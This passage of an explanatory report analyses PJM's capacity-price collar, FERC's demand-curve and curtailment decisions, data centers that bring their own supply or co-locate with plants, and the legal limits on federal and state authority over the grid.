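The other two years include higher local prices. Without the collar, capacity would have cost $542.83 in Dominion's zone for 2027/28 and $776.69 in Commonwealth Edison's zone around Chicago for 2028/29. The Commonwealth Edison price accounts for about $1.7 billion of the 2028/29 difference. PJM draws separate demand curves for areas that may have trouble importing enough power, so a local price can exceed the regional maximum.

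For a 3 kW household outside those two zones, the cap saves about $65 in the first year, $215 in the second and $252 in the third, before adjustments. The totals for the three years add up to $26.1 billion, close to the $27 billion that Shapiro's office said the cap could save over several years.

These totals overstate the saving for customers whose suppliers have their own plants or long contracts. The reruns also assume plant owners would have made the same offers without a cap, and leave out any new plants that higher prices might have brought to later auctions. If such plants had lowered later prices, the cap's net saving would be smaller.

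The uncapped prices also depend partly on the demand curve that PJM sets. In the last two auctions, supply was so short that, without the cap, the regional price would have reached the top of that curve regardless of what the most expensive plant asked for. The savings for those years are therefore mostly the difference between two maximum prices that FERC approved.

### The higher maximum FERC approved in January 2026

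On 21 January 2026, five days after the White House announcement, FERC approved a new demand curve for the auctions from 2028/29 onward. The market monitor objected that the curve would produce a maximum price of $526/MW-day. Parameters the monitor considered more appropriate would have set the maximum at $390 and saved customers billions of dollars, Utility Dive reported. The actual maximum for the July auction was about $555.

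FERC dismissed the objection. Its chair, Laura Swett, said the new curve would reduce volatility and customers' exposure to high prices compared with the existing rules, and would do more to attract and keep power plants. Commissioner David Rosner wrote in a concurrence that PJM had provided robust support for the curve. He also praised it for winning over a supermajority of PJM's stakeholders, arguing that a market design "straight out of an economics textbook" won't work if the people it serves don't believe in it.

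Broad support makes a rule more likely to last, but it is weak evidence that the price is right. Independent power producers, which supported the curve, earn more when the maximum price is higher.

The new curve had little effect on the July auction because the collar overrode most of it, but it greatly affects estimates of how much the collar saves. The regional saving for 2028/29 would be about $3.3 billion, a quarter of PJM's estimate, if measured against the monitor's $390 maximum. The curve will matter more directly when the collar ends. It already affects the backstop auction, because PJM took that auction's $555 limit from the curve.

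### Two more years

The collar was due to expire after the 2027/28 auction. In February, PJM asked FERC to extend it through 2029/30, as the signers had wanted. PJM argued that supply would remain tight because of rapid growth in demand, plant retirements, government policies and the slow arrival of new plants. It said the collar would protect customers while PJM and its members worked on wider reforms, and would still allow prices high enough to encourage existing plants to stay open.

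FERC accepted the extension on 28 April, describing it as a temporary way to limit volatility while PJM considers fundamental changes to the market. The extension covers every capacity auction for the two years, including the smaller follow-up auctions.

Rosner voted for the extension with reservations. In his concurrence, he sympathized with the protesters' concerns and warned that extending the collar without other changes "will only make the situation in PJM more challenging". He was relying on PJM to finance new plants through the backstop auction and reform its market, and on the states to improve their permitting and procurement rules. The backstop auction has since been delayed to March 2027, while the cap has already applied to another capacity auction.

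PJM has scheduled the 2029/30 auction, the last under the collar, for 9 December 2026. Consumer advocates from Maryland and four other states have asked FERC to postpone it because the forecast includes speculative data centers. PJM wants to go ahead, citing the existing price caps and the disruption a delay would cause, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026).

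The cap limits the cost of a bad forecast but doesn't eliminate it. At July's prices and quantities, the difference between the cap and the floor is worth about $7.6 billion a year. Only a forecast that was far too high would cost that much. In the July auction, the requirement would have had to be more than 8,000 MW lower for the price to fall below the cap, and about 11,000 MW lower for it to reach the floor.

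### Does the cap keep new plants away?

The basic argument against a cap is that investors use high prices to decide where to build. PJM accepts part of this argument, acknowledging in its last two auction reports that a cap below the normal demand curve can reduce investment and therefore supply.

The amount of new capacity has fallen while the cap has been in place. New plants and upgrades supplied nearly 2,700 MW in the auction for 2026/27, according to PJM, then 774 MW the next year and 525 MW the year after. But the cap applied to all three auctions, and the largest addition came three months after FERC approved it. The decline may have happened because the July 2024 price had already brought in the projects that were quickest to finish.

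The 793 MW that PJM would have bought without the collar in December 2025 is better evidence. PJM turned down this capacity because the offers were above the cap. Some owners had approval to offer above the cap based on their costs, and others were subject to a minimum offer price. About 660 MW of the capacity was in Commonwealth Edison's zone. Accepting all 793 MW would have reduced the region's shortfall by about 12%.

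It would also have been expensive. The extra $9.9 billion, spread over 793 MW, comes to about $12.5 million per megawatt for a single year, more than three times the cost of building the same amount of gas capacity at $3,000 per kW. Most of that money would have gone to owners whose plants PJM was buying anyway.

Supporters of the cap reply that developers couldn't have built new plants in time at any price. PJM held the three auctions about 11, 18 and 23 months before their delivery years, while a gas turbine takes about 40 months to plan and build. In discussing the July 2026 results with Power Magazine, a PJM official, Bressler, also raised the question of whether developers had time to respond to a higher price.

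Price also wasn't the only obstacle for projects already under way. In July 2025, more than 46,000 MW of plants had approval to connect but weren't built, which PJM (2025) attributed to permitting, supply chains and "evolving project economics". A higher capacity price could help with project economics but wouldn't get a plant its permits. Charles River Associates describes another case, in which the developer of a gas plant of about 1,500 MW withdrew from the connection queue because of the estimated cost of connecting. A higher capacity price might have made that cost affordable.

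The timing argument is strong for the capped years, but investors care about a plant's income over decades. A developer that started a gas turbine after the July 2026 auction would finish it in late 2029, about six months before the last capped year ends. The cap would therefore directly reduce the turbine's income only slightly. Even a 100 MW combined-cycle plant that operated for a full year under the cap would earn only about $6.5 million less than at a price of $555, a difference equal to 2% of its building cost.

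The greater risk is that investors will expect more caps. Officials first capped prices for two auctions, then extended the cap to four, so a developer deciding now has to consider that they might extend it again. Julia Hoos, an analyst at the research firm Aurora, told Utility Dive that lower prices were politically attractive in the short term but that PJM was well on its way to "facing an intervention doom loop".

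So far, PJM has probably lost some existing capacity but few new plants because of the cap. The effect on plants that could open in the 2030s is harder to measure, because there is no record of developers that decide not to apply. Some companies were still planning projects after FERC approved the cap. *PJM Auction Results Deliver Clear Market Signal*, an industry press release in pv magazine from July 2025, warned against more political intervention but noted that several developers had announced projects in the region over the past year. But part of that year came before the cap, and announcing a project is much easier than financing one.

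### Two prices for the same capacity

Under the full plan, PJM would pay about $325/MW-day for capacity from existing plants and an average of up to $555 for capacity from new ones, although both count equally toward meeting demand. The main argument for having two prices is that it costs less than raising the price for all capacity. Raising the regular price by $230 for all 138,318 MW bought in July would cost about $11.6 billion a year. Paying the extra $230 only for 6,831 MW of new capacity would cost $573 million, about a twentieth as much.

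But having two prices can lead PJM to replace an old plant that would have been cheaper to keep. Suppose the owner of an old plant with 100 MW of unforced capacity needs $400/MW-day to pay for repairs. PJM would reject that offer at a cap of $325, and the owner couldn't bid in the backstop auction just to keep the plant open. If the plant closed and PJM replaced it with a new one at $555, customers would pay about $5.7 million more a year for the same capacity than they would have at $400. PJM's payments to delay closures would prevent this only in some cases.

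The new plants will also reduce what older plants earn, because their offers at zero will lower the regular auction price once the shortage eases. The price floor limits the drop only until May 2030.

A developer that builds without a backstop contract faces a similar problem, because its plant will earn the regular price, which officials have shown they are willing to cap. The developer may be safer waiting to see whether PJM offers another round of long contracts. Hoos thinks PJM will find it hard to return to normal after an auction that was supposed to happen only once. If enough developers wait, the regular auctions will keep falling short and PJM will need another backstop.

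### What happens after 2029/30

The collar does not cover the auction for 2030/31, which PJM plans to hold in May 2027. Without another extension, the full demand curve will apply again. If PJM were still several thousand megawatts short and the maximum price stayed near $555, the same amount of capacity would cost about $28 billion, compared with $16.4 billion in July. Customers would start paying the higher price in June 2030.

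The signers wanted a reformed market in place by then. According to Lahvis and colleagues, PJM went further in May 2026, saying its current market could not secure enough capacity because it offers only one-year prices. Analysts at Jefferies expect reforms that would lower capacity prices by tying them more closely to the cost of keeping existing plants running. That could make the two-price system permanent, since prices based on those costs would not pay for a new plant.

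Exelon, which owns Commonwealth Edison and other utilities, proposed a different change. *Exelon, Invenergy complaints at FERC seek capacity market changes* (Howland, 2026) reports that on 3 November the company asked FERC to order PJM to adopt a "prompt" auction. In a prompt auction, the grid operator buys capacity shortly before the delivery year, when it knows much better which data centers will be running. But by then it would be too late to build a plant in response to the price, so developers would have to rely on long contracts or their own expectations of future prices.

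## Data centers that bring their own power or accept curtailment

Under the Statement of Principles, a data center can avoid paying for the new power plants by procuring its own new capacity or by agreeing to let the grid cut its power in a shortage. PJM's backstop plan credits both, because each reduces the capacity PJM has to buy. In August 2026, PJM asked FERC to go further and put new data centers that brought no supply among the first to lose power. FERC rejected that request in October, so both options are voluntary for now.

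### What counts as new supply

A data center company usually brings supply through a bilateral contract with a partner it finds either on its own or through the matching service that Charles River Associates runs for PJM.

PJM's *CIFP Framework for Service During Periods of Insufficient Resource Adequacy* (2026), the July version of its curtailment plan, would have counted broadly the same new supply as the backstop auction. A new plant could take over the connection rights of a closed or closing one, or use spare room on an existing plant's connection. The extra capacity from switching a plant to a more efficient fuel would also have counted, although it can't win a backstop contract. A plant kept open by a federal emergency order would not have counted.

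The new plant could be anywhere in PJM, although states and utilities could add their own location rules. Its size would depend on its reliability rating. At the 2029/30 multiplier of 0.9232, a 100 MW data center needs about 92 MW of unforced capacity. The table shows how much of each type of plant would provide that, using PJM's ratings for the same year.

| Type of plant | Rating | Plant needed for a 100 MW data center |
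| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear | 96% | 96 MW |
| Gas turbine without backup fuel | 59% | 156 MW |
| Solar panels that track the sun | 7% | 1,319 MW |

PJM would have applied this test only in the plant's first year, which favors the data center because the plant's rating can fall later. For 2028/29, a 100 MW data center could have covered itself with a 140 MW gas turbine at the 67% rating. A year later, at 59%, the same turbine would have been about 10 MW short of the data center's needs, and the rest of PJM would have had to make up the difference.

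For ten years, the plant's owner would also have had to accept whatever price the regular auctions produced. The commitment could end sooner if PJM went three years in a row without needing the curtailment program.

### Is it cheaper than paying the charge?

Avoiding the backstop charge is a fairly weak reason to sign a contract for a new plant. Under PJM's July figures, a 100 MW data center in AEP's Ohio area would have been responsible for about $6.4 million a year in top-ups. To cover itself fully, it would have needed 94 MW of unforced capacity. If a new plant needed $555/MW-day and the regular auctions paid $325, the data center would have had to pay the difference, $7.9 million a year.

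Paying the charge is cheaper in this example because PJM planned to buy only about 76 MW for this data center, not the full 94 MW. If PJM ends up buying only 630 MW, the charge will be much smaller and a private contract will be even harder to justify.

Companies have other reasons to sign a contract. It can fix the price of energy as well as capacity, and it protects the company from sharing the cost of a neighbor's canceled project. The curtailment plan would have added a stronger reason, because a data center with its own new supply would generally have been exempt from early power cuts.

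### The contracts so far

The largest recent deal in PJM combines new and existing capacity. On 6 October 2026, Google agreed to buy 890 MW for 20 years from expansions at 11 of Constellation's nuclear units in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey. It also signed a 15-year agreement for 2,700 MW from Constellation's existing plants, according to *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter.

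So only a quarter of the 3,590 MW is new. If Google uses the other 2,700 MW for new data centers, PJM will need new supply to replace it for other customers. If Google uses it for data centers that are already running, the contract mostly changes who pays Constellation.

At a rating of 96%, the 890 MW would provide about 854 MW of unforced capacity. That is more than the 630 MW PJM may need to buy, but only the part serving new Google data centers due to open by 2028/29 would reduce the purchase. The first expansion is expected by 2028 and the last by the end of 2032.

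Constellation plans to invest more than $4.3 billion in the expansions, or about $4.8 million per megawatt. Gayed calculates that this equals roughly 41 years of capacity income at the $325 cap, and concludes that capped auctions can't fund such projects. The comparison exaggerates the problem because a nuclear plant also earns money by selling energy around the clock. But it shows why an owner would want a long contract before investing.

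Two earlier nuclear deals in Pennsylvania differ in whether they add capacity to the grid. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island that had closed in 2019, which allowed Constellation to start work on reopening it. Reopening the reactor adds about 835 MW. In 2025 Amazon agreed to buy up to 1,920 MW from Talen's Susquehanna plant, which was already running. That deal gives Amazon a steady supply but adds no capacity to the region.

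### A faster route to the grid

A data center's new plant is of little use until it can connect to the grid. On 9 June 2026 FERC approved PJM's Expedited Interconnection Track, which lets a few large projects skip the regular queue. PJM set 31 July as the opening date for the first applications.

The track will take up to 20 "shovel ready" projects over two years, according to a concurrence by one of FERC's commissioners. To qualify, a developer needs the state to commit to speeding up its decision on the plant's site, so that the plant can open within three years. The commissioner warned that the order "will not by itself get badly needed steel in the ground", because developers still need financing, equipment and permits.

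Requiring the state's commitment is sensible because a fast study is wasted if the permit takes another four years. It also gives governors some influence over which plants go first. But even a project that applied on the first day and met the deadline might not open until 2029, a year after the shortage that the backstop procurement is meant to fill.

Other projects must use the regular process, which can be strict. Oklo, a nuclear reactor company, applied in April 2026 to connect a 750 MW project. PJM identified six problems with the application in May and five more in June, and removed the project from the study round in August. Oklo said it had fixed the first six in time. FERC denied Oklo's complaint in September, finding that Oklo had not shown that PJM broke its rules (Troutman Energy Report).

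### From "connect and manage" to a curtailment plan

PJM first tried to make curtailment compulsory in 2025, when it proposed a category called non-capacity-backed load. PJM would not have bought capacity for these users, and they would have had to cut their demand in a shortage. Opposition to making the category mandatory "reached a fever pitch" in September and October, and PJM dropped it, according to *Standby or Stand Firm*, a history of the consultation published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Google, Microsoft and Constellation wanted PJM to improve its load forecasts first, so that it would not base new rules on exaggerated demand.

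The board revived the idea in January 2026 under the name "connect and manage". A data center could connect without waiting for new power plants, but PJM would have it cut its demand early in a shortage. In July the board renamed the plan the Interim Resource Adequacy Service. PJM explained that the plan covered the service a data center receives after it connects, not the connection itself.

The board also changed its position on who should pay for capacity. In January it wanted to keep buying capacity for these data centers in the regular auctions and charging for it. By July it planned to exclude any large load that was not in the 2028/29 forecast, starting with the 2029/30 auction, until that load had enough new supply. The board wrote that existing customers should not bear higher capacity costs caused by data centers that bring no supply.

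That change would have done more to reduce household bills than curtailment, but in November the market monitor was still asking PJM to remove data centers from the 2029/30 forecast.

### Who would have lost power, and in what order

PJM filed the plan with FERC on 13 August. It would have applied from 1 June 2027 to new large loads of at least 50 MW. The details below come from the July design.

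Anything not yet running by that date would have counted as new, including growth at an existing site. If a 30 MW data center grew to 60 MW, for example, the extra 30 MW would have been subject to the plan. PJM would have counted buildings on the same site within a one-mile radius together, making it harder to avoid the threshold by splitting a project.

Each year PJM would have compared two numbers: its capacity shortage, and the amount of new large load without new supply. The smaller of the two would have been the most it could cut under the plan. Suppose PJM was 6,000 MW short and had 10,000 MW of uncovered new load. It would have assigned 60% of that load to the program, so a zone with 2,000 MW would have been responsible for 1,200 MW. If PJM needed to cut only 3,000 MW on a particular afternoon, that zone's share would have been 600 MW. (This leaves out the conversion from unforced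 capacity.)

If the shortage was 12,000 MW instead, PJM would have assigned all 10,000 MW to the program and still been 2,000 MW short.

In an emergency, PJM's operators would normally have taken these steps in order:

1. Stop deliveries that use transmission service without a guarantee.
2. Cut the new large loads in the program.
3. Call on demand response, the customers that PJM pays to reduce their use.
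4. Take further emergency measures, ending with forced blackouts for other customers.

Operators could have changed the order if the grid required it. In the second step, data centers that had not arranged new supply could have lost power before those whose plants were late. If a new plant was running but broke down during the shortage, its data center would have kept its exemption, and the plant's owner would have faced the usual penalties.

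PJM would have told each utility how many megawatts to cut, and the utility would have had ten minutes to do it. The utility and the state would have chosen which data centers to curtail.

A data center could keep its computers running on its own generators, where its permits allowed, as long as it stopped drawing power from the grid. Under the plan, a company with enough generators would have faced fuel and maintenance costs more than lost work. Companies without enough would have had to move computing jobs elsewhere or stop them at short notice.

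The July design set no limit on how many hours a year a data center could lose grid power. PJM said this would happen in limited circumstances, but a developer would have had to guess how often. That would have made it hard to decide how much fuel to store, or whether to build a permanent power plant instead.

PJM wanted other customers in the zone to compensate data centers for each reduction, at half the rate that applies in more serious emergencies. It reasoned that the data centers were providing a service by protecting everyone else from blackouts. The opposing view is that they would be helping to end a shortage they had caused. The board left room for states to decide who would pay, and whether data center companies should forgo payment in keeping with the White House pledge.

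### Why FERC rejected the plan

On 9 October FERC accepted PJM's definition of a large load and its registry, but rejected the curtailment program and the related rules for bringing new capacity.

FERC's first objection concerned jurisdiction. The Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over wholesale sales and interstate transmission but, the commissioners wrote, "leaves to the states alone 'any other sale'", most notably retail sales (SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026), quoting The Hill). Most data centers buy their power at retail. Gayed quotes FERC's finding that several provisions "appear to place obligations directly on eligible new large loads" and would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed".

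PJM had tried to avoid this problem with a plan to give each zone a number of megawatts to cut and let utilities and states choose the customers. But under PJM's rules, those customers would still have had to come from a particular group, so a utility could have chosen between two new data centers but could not have cut an old data center or a steel mill instead.

According to Troutman Energy Report, the second objection was that PJM had not shown the plan to be just and reasonable and not unduly discriminatory or preferential. Federal law lets a grid operator treat customers differently if it can point to a relevant difference between them. PJM argued that new large loads without new supply were pushing the region below its reliability standard.

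The cutoffs made that case harder to defend. A 100 MW data center that opened in June 2027 could have lost power before an identical one that opened in May, even though both would add the same amount to demand. Two unrelated 49 MW data centers would have been exempt, but a single 50 MW one would not. Any workable rule needs a starting date and a minimum size, but PJM would have to explain why the ones it chose reflected a real difference in what customers cost the system.

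Commissioner David Rosner agreed with the result in a separate statement. The decision does not prevent PJM from filing another plan. A new version might meet the second objection with better evidence, but to meet the first, PJM would have to change who imposes the obligation.

FERC had already rejected a stricter approach in March 2026, when it denied a complaint from the market monitor, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies IMM Complaint*. The monitor wanted PJM to be able to refuse or delay new large loads until it had enough capacity to serve them, in effect putting them in a queue. FERC found that reliability standards require PJM to identify a capacity shortage but not to fix it. It stressed that the denial was not a judgment on how serious the issues were.

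### What the decision leaves to the states

States can still do much of what PJM proposed. A state regulator could approve a cheaper rate for data centers that accept power interruptions, or require every new data center above a certain size to take that rate. It could also tell utilities to cut power to data centers before homes when PJM orders emergency reductions.

New Jersey has already passed a law that PJM's July design cites as an example of a state program to reduce peak demand. Such programs can lower an area's backstop charge.

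A state that sets strict rules faces most of the drawbacks but shares the benefits with other states. If Ohio made its data centers cut 1,000 MW during a regional shortage, that would help protect customers in Maryland and Virginia too, but some developers might move to a state that promised uninterrupted power. PJM's plan would have applied the same rule everywhere, which was its main advantage over separate state programs.

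The PJM governors' group wanted a guarantee that ordinary customers would not lose power before large data centers. After FERC's decision, that guarantee has to come mainly from the states.

### Data centers built beside power plants

A data center can also connect directly to a power plant, an arrangement known as co-location. This can reduce the need for new transmission lines, but the data center may still depend on the grid when the plant breaks down. FERC began examining PJM's rules for co-location in February 2025 and in December ordered PJM to rewrite them.

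Some parties argued that these arrangements were a matter for the states. FERC disagreed, citing its exclusive authority over how power plants connect to the interstate grid, according to JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load*. This is consistent with its October decision, because the co-location rules let the company that buys transmission service for a data center choose which service to buy, while the curtailment plan would have imposed a condition on customers who had not chosen it.

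The December order created three new services alongside the existing one.

| Service | What the data center can take from the grid | Capacity charge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network service | All the power it needs | Yes |
| Interim network service | Power without a guarantee, until the necessary grid upgrades are finished | No |
| Firm contract demand | Up to a fixed amount | Yes, for that amount |
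| Non-firm contract demand | Power only when the lines have room and there is no emergency | No |

Mondaq's *FERC Orders PJM to Revise Tariff to Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement* gives the example of a 1,000 MW data center next to a 900 MW power plant. The data center could buy 100 MW of firm service instead of paying for the full 1,000 MW. If the plant failed, the data center would have to reduce its use to 100 MW. According to *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*, a summary by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, the two contract-demand services require a separate meter for the data center and automatic equipment to enforce such limits.

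FERC also objected to an older practice called netting, in which a customer subtracts the output of its own generator from its demand. PJM had designed the rule for small users, such as buildings with rooftop solar. FERC's *Order On Show Cause Proceeding Directing Compliance Filings Establishing Paper Hearing* (2025) found that netting by large users left some demand out of PJM's planning and shifted costs to others. PJM proposed revised rules in February 2026. In June FERC changed two parts of its earlier decision, asked for further revisions, and addressed a 50 MW threshold for netting (Blank Rome (2026); Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026)).

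Whether co-locating a data center with a power plant benefits other customers depends mostly on whether the plant is new. If an existing 900 MW nuclear plant starts serving a data center next door, other customers lose about 864 MW of unforced capacity. Connecting the same data center to the grid in the ordinary way would raise PJM's capacity requirement by about 831 MW, so the shortage is about the same either way.

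### One study for plants and data centers

A company that wants to build both a power plant and a data center currently has to go through two separate studies, PJM's and the local utility's, which may finish years apart. On 16 November 2026, PJM proposed studying the two together in a one-year review, Howland reported.

The proposal responds to a June order in which FERC (2026) described complaints that grid operators were not integrating large loads efficiently. Other grid operators filed plans at the same time, and some put more emphasis on flexible demand or on data centers that bring their own capacity.

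By studying a power plant and a data center together, PJM could find savings that it would miss by studying them separately. If a developer puts a 500 MW plant near a 500 MW data center, much of the power will not have to travel far, and the grid may need fewer new lines. PJM would also see the combined effect of the two projects before either was built.

After PJM finished its one-year study, the developer would still have to build the plant and the transmission company would have to build any upgrades, so connecting would take longer than a year. The study could also run late, since PJM's earlier process broke down when too many projects applied. FERC still has to decide whether to accept the proposal.

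### Does a flexible data center really need no new capacity?

In principle, a data center that always cut its demand in time would need no capacity from PJM, because it would not draw power from the grid when supply is tight. FERC accepted this reasoning for non-firm co-located service, which carries no capacity charge because PJM does not have to plan for the load.

Curtailment gets harder as more data centers agree to it. Suppose PJM's plants can supply 150,000 MW on a hot day. With 1,000 MW of flexible data centers, PJM would have to start cutting their power when other customers used more than 149,000 MW. With 10,000 MW, it would have to start at 140,000 MW, a level other customers would reach much more often. A company that agreed to a few hours of curtailment a year could face several days. If its contract capped the hours, PJM would need other capacity for the rest.

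A data center that runs on its own backup generators during a shortage still needs capacity, but it has bought that capacity itself. This is good for other customers' bills, but less good for people living nearby if the generators burn diesel. Air-quality permits may limit how long the generators can run, and fuel deliveries could be a problem in a winter storm lasting several days.

The benefit to other customers also depends on PJM's accounting. If PJM leaves 100 MW of flexible demand out of its requirement, it needs about 94 MW less capacity. At a top-up of $230/MW-day, that would cut the cost of the backstop contracts by $7.9 million a year. If PJM keeps that demand in its forecast, it will try to buy the capacity anyway.

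The regular auction price would respond much less. Bringing the July 2026 price below the cap would have required at least 8,500 MW of flexible data centers, which supports the board's January argument against exempting them from regular capacity charges.

Under PJM's June draft, a data center's promise to cut its use generally had to last only through 2032/33. After that, the data center could ask for ordinary service, and PJM would need capacity it had not bought. A longer promise would solve this, but few companies can say how flexible their computing will be in the 2040s.

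The exemption from the backstop charge is therefore reasonable if the data center can cut its use for as long as a shortage lasts and PJM plans on that basis. The exemption does not address the effect on energy prices, because a data center that PJM cut off for 100 hours a year would still draw power for the other 8,660. Energy makes up more than three times as much of PJM's wholesale cost as capacity.

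## What the federal government can and cannot order PJM to do

Neither the White House nor the governors can write PJM's market rules. Those rules are in tariffs and agreements that PJM files with FERC, and they change only when FERC accepts a new filing or orders a change. The Statement of Principles was neither a filing nor a FERC order, and it wasn't a contract because PJM never signed it. PJM could therefore have ignored it without breaking any law.

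It had influence anyway, because the people who signed it hold other powers that matter to PJM.

| Who | Can | Cannot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| President | Nominate FERC's commissioners and choose its chair | Set PJM's rules or prices |
| Energy Department | Issue temporary emergency orders and propose rules to FERC | Adopt those rules itself |
| FERC | Accept, reject or suspend PJM's proposals, and replace rules it finds unlawful | Set retail rates or order a company to build a power plant |
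| PJM's board | Propose changes to the capacity market | Bill retail customers |
| PJM's members | Elect the board and vote on some of its filings | Stop the board from filing a complaint at FERC |
| States | Set retail rates and approve sites for power plants | Set wholesale prices |

Congress could move these boundaries by amending the Federal Power Act, the 1935 law behind most of them.

### How PJM changes a rule, and how FERC can

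Section 205 of the act lets a utility, including a grid operator such as PJM, propose its own rates and rules. FERC has 60 days to decide whether the proposal is "just and reasonable" and free of undue discrimination. If FERC does nothing, the proposal takes effect.

The "just and reasonable" test favors PJM. *A “Grave Legitimacy Crisis” at PJM* (Altenburg, 2026) explains that several designs can pass the test, and that FERC must generally accept the one PJM chose even if the commissioners would have preferred another. FERC can reject a proposal, suspend it for up to five months or send it to a hearing, but it generally can't substitute its own version.

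PJM filed the backstop plan on 31 July 2026, and FERC suspended it 60 days later, on 29 September. FERC could describe what it disliked and invite a new filing, but it could not rewrite the plan under section 205. It also could not have made technology companies the bidders, because PJM had not proposed that.

Section 206 gives FERC more freedom, but someone must first show that the existing rule is unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory. FERC can then choose any replacement that meets the legal standard. Anyone can file a complaint under this section, and FERC can also open a case itself.

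Many cases fail at the first step. In May 2026, FERC turned down two solar developers who wanted to leave PJM's connection process without a penalty. They had not met their burden of proof under section 206, according to a digest of FERC orders by the lawyer Ben Duwve.

To impose an emergency auction on its own, FERC would have had to find PJM's old backstop rule unlawful and then design a replacement. Pressing PJM to file a replacement was easier, and FERC had started doing so before the White House got involved. In December 2025, FERC told PJM to report by 19 January on possible changes to the backstop, according to a FERC release reprinted in Certrec's *FERC Directs Nation’s Largest Grid Operator to Create New Rules*.

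### The line between wholesale and retail

Section 201 of the Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over wholesale sales and interstate transmission. It leaves other sales, power plants, and local distribution lines to the states. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) acknowledges that states will keep regulating where developers may build, which companies may make retail sales to large loads, and the terms of those sales.

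The two markets constantly affect each other, so the Supreme Court has had to define the limits of each regulator's authority. It decided two of the main cases in 2016.

*FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association* upheld, 6–2, a FERC rule on demand response. The rule required grid operators to pay customers who cut their use the same price they paid power plants for energy. Plant owners argued that this regulated retail customers. The court reasoned that the payments took place in the wholesale market and directly affected wholesale prices, while states still set every retail rate and could keep their customers out of the program. A federal rule can therefore have a large effect on retail customers and still be lawful, but FERC can't set a retail rate, even if that would greatly improve the wholesale market.

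*Hughes v. Talen Energy Marketing* concerned the limits of state authority. Maryland officials thought PJM's capacity auctions were not producing enough new plants in the state. They chose a developer, CPV, to build a gas plant and ordered local utilities to sign a 20-year contract with it. CPV had to sell its capacity in PJM's auction. If the auction price was below the contract price, the utilities paid CPV the difference, and if it was above, CPV paid the difference to them.

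All eight justices held that federal law overrode Maryland's program, because the state had set its own price for a wholesale sale in place of the one FERC approved. They left states free to encourage new plants in other ways, such as tax incentives or direct subsidies, as long as the support did not depend on selling in PJM's auction.

PJM's backstop contract works in nearly the same way as Maryland's, but it is lawful for PJM because it would be part of a wholesale tariff approved by FERC. This helps explain why 13 governors had to ask PJM to hold such an auction when they could not safely hold one themselves.

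### Could FERC charge data centers directly?

If FERC ordered every data center of 50 MW or more in PJM to pay $50,000 per megawatt each year for new power plants, it would in effect be raising a retail price, because most data centers buy their power at retail. FERC could not justify the charge by showing that more plants would lower wholesale prices.

If PJM billed a supplier $50,000 for each megawatt of new data center demand the supplier served, the charge would be wholesale. The supplier might pass on the full charge, but the state or the supplier's contract would determine that. A rule that also required the supplier to pass the charge on to data centers would probably exceed federal authority, because PJM would be deciding what a retail customer pays.

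In *New York v. FERC* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld FERC's authority over transmission service that retail customers buy separately from their power. Where a state allows separate purchases, a data center can be a direct customer under PJM's tariff, and FERC can approve what it pays to use the lines. FERC's authority to add the cost of power plants to a transmission bill is much less clear.

Once FERC approves a wholesale charge, a state regulator can choose which retail customers pay it, but it generally can't stop a utility from recovering the money. The Supreme Court applied that principle in *Nantahala Power & Light v. Thornburg* (1986). To protect households from the backstop charge, a state would therefore have to assign it to other customers rather than disallow it.

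### Emergency orders from the Energy Department

The Energy Department has one power that doesn't depend on FERC or PJM. Section 202(c) lets the energy secretary order plants to run, or electricity to be delivered, during an emergency. An order that conflicts with environmental rules lasts at most 90 days, but the secretary can renew it.

The department has used this power in PJM in two different ways. One was an order in August 2026 that required PJM and Constellation to keep two units at the Eddystone plant in Pennsylvania available for 90 days, from 23 August to 20 November, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). Constellation had planned to close the units in 2025. The Natural Resources Defense Council, the Sierra Club and three other groups asked the department to reconsider. The department let the request lapse in October, which counts as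 a denial.

The other orders dealt with hot weather and lasted only days. At PJM's request, the Department of Energy authorized the use of backup generators from 30 June as a last resort, around the start of the highest level of grid emergency. PJM nearly had to use them on the evening of 2 July, according to the Department of Energy's extension order (2026). PJM expected demand of about 140,000 MW on both days of the next weekend. The department issued further orders on 14 July and 1 September, which also directed PJM to run specified plants.

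The Department of Energy's short orders are easier to defend because PJM had asked for them and the danger was hours or days away. Its orders to keep plants from closing are based partly on forecast shortages. In one 2026 order, the department cited PJM's projections of low reserves and the national energy emergency that Trump had declared. The statute lists a shortage of generating facilities as a possible emergency, which helps the department's case. But if a shortage expected over several years qualifies, the secretary could keep almost any plant open indefinitely by renewing the order every 90 days.

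Turning on data centers' backup generators has much the same effect as the curtailment plan FERC rejected in October, but it lasts a few days and is done under a different law.

Section 202(c) orders can't do what the Statement mainly asked for. They expire in 90 days, so they give banks no reason to lend money for a new plant, and they don't make data centers pay for one.

### The October 2025 proposal and FERC's June order

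The Energy Department can also propose a rule to FERC under section 403 of the 1977 law that created the department. FERC has to consider the proposal but doesn't have to adopt it.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright used this power on 23 October 2025 to propose that FERC standardize how large loads connect to the transmission system. Until then, this had mostly been left to utilities and states. According to the law firm White & Case, the proposal covered facilities of 20 MW or more and would have made each one pay 100% of the cost of the grid upgrades it needed. It also called for studying large loads together with power plants. Nearly 175 companies, agencies and other parties sent FERC more than 3,500 pages of comments.

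Many expected a national rule. Instead, on 18 June 2026, FERC opened section 206 cases against individual grid operators, including PJM. Its preliminary finding was that PJM's tariff appeared unlawful because it lacked clear provisions on four subjects:

- how large loads apply for transmission service, how PJM or its utilities study them, and how they must operate afterward;
- what grid upgrades for large loads cost, with a standard agreement for recovering the money;
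- service for flexible large loads that can limit their use of the grid;
- terms for power plants connecting near a large load.

In an order to show cause, FERC gave PJM and its transmission owners 60 days to defend the existing tariff or explain how they would fix it. It also suggested a threshold of 50 MW, compared with Wright's 20 MW.

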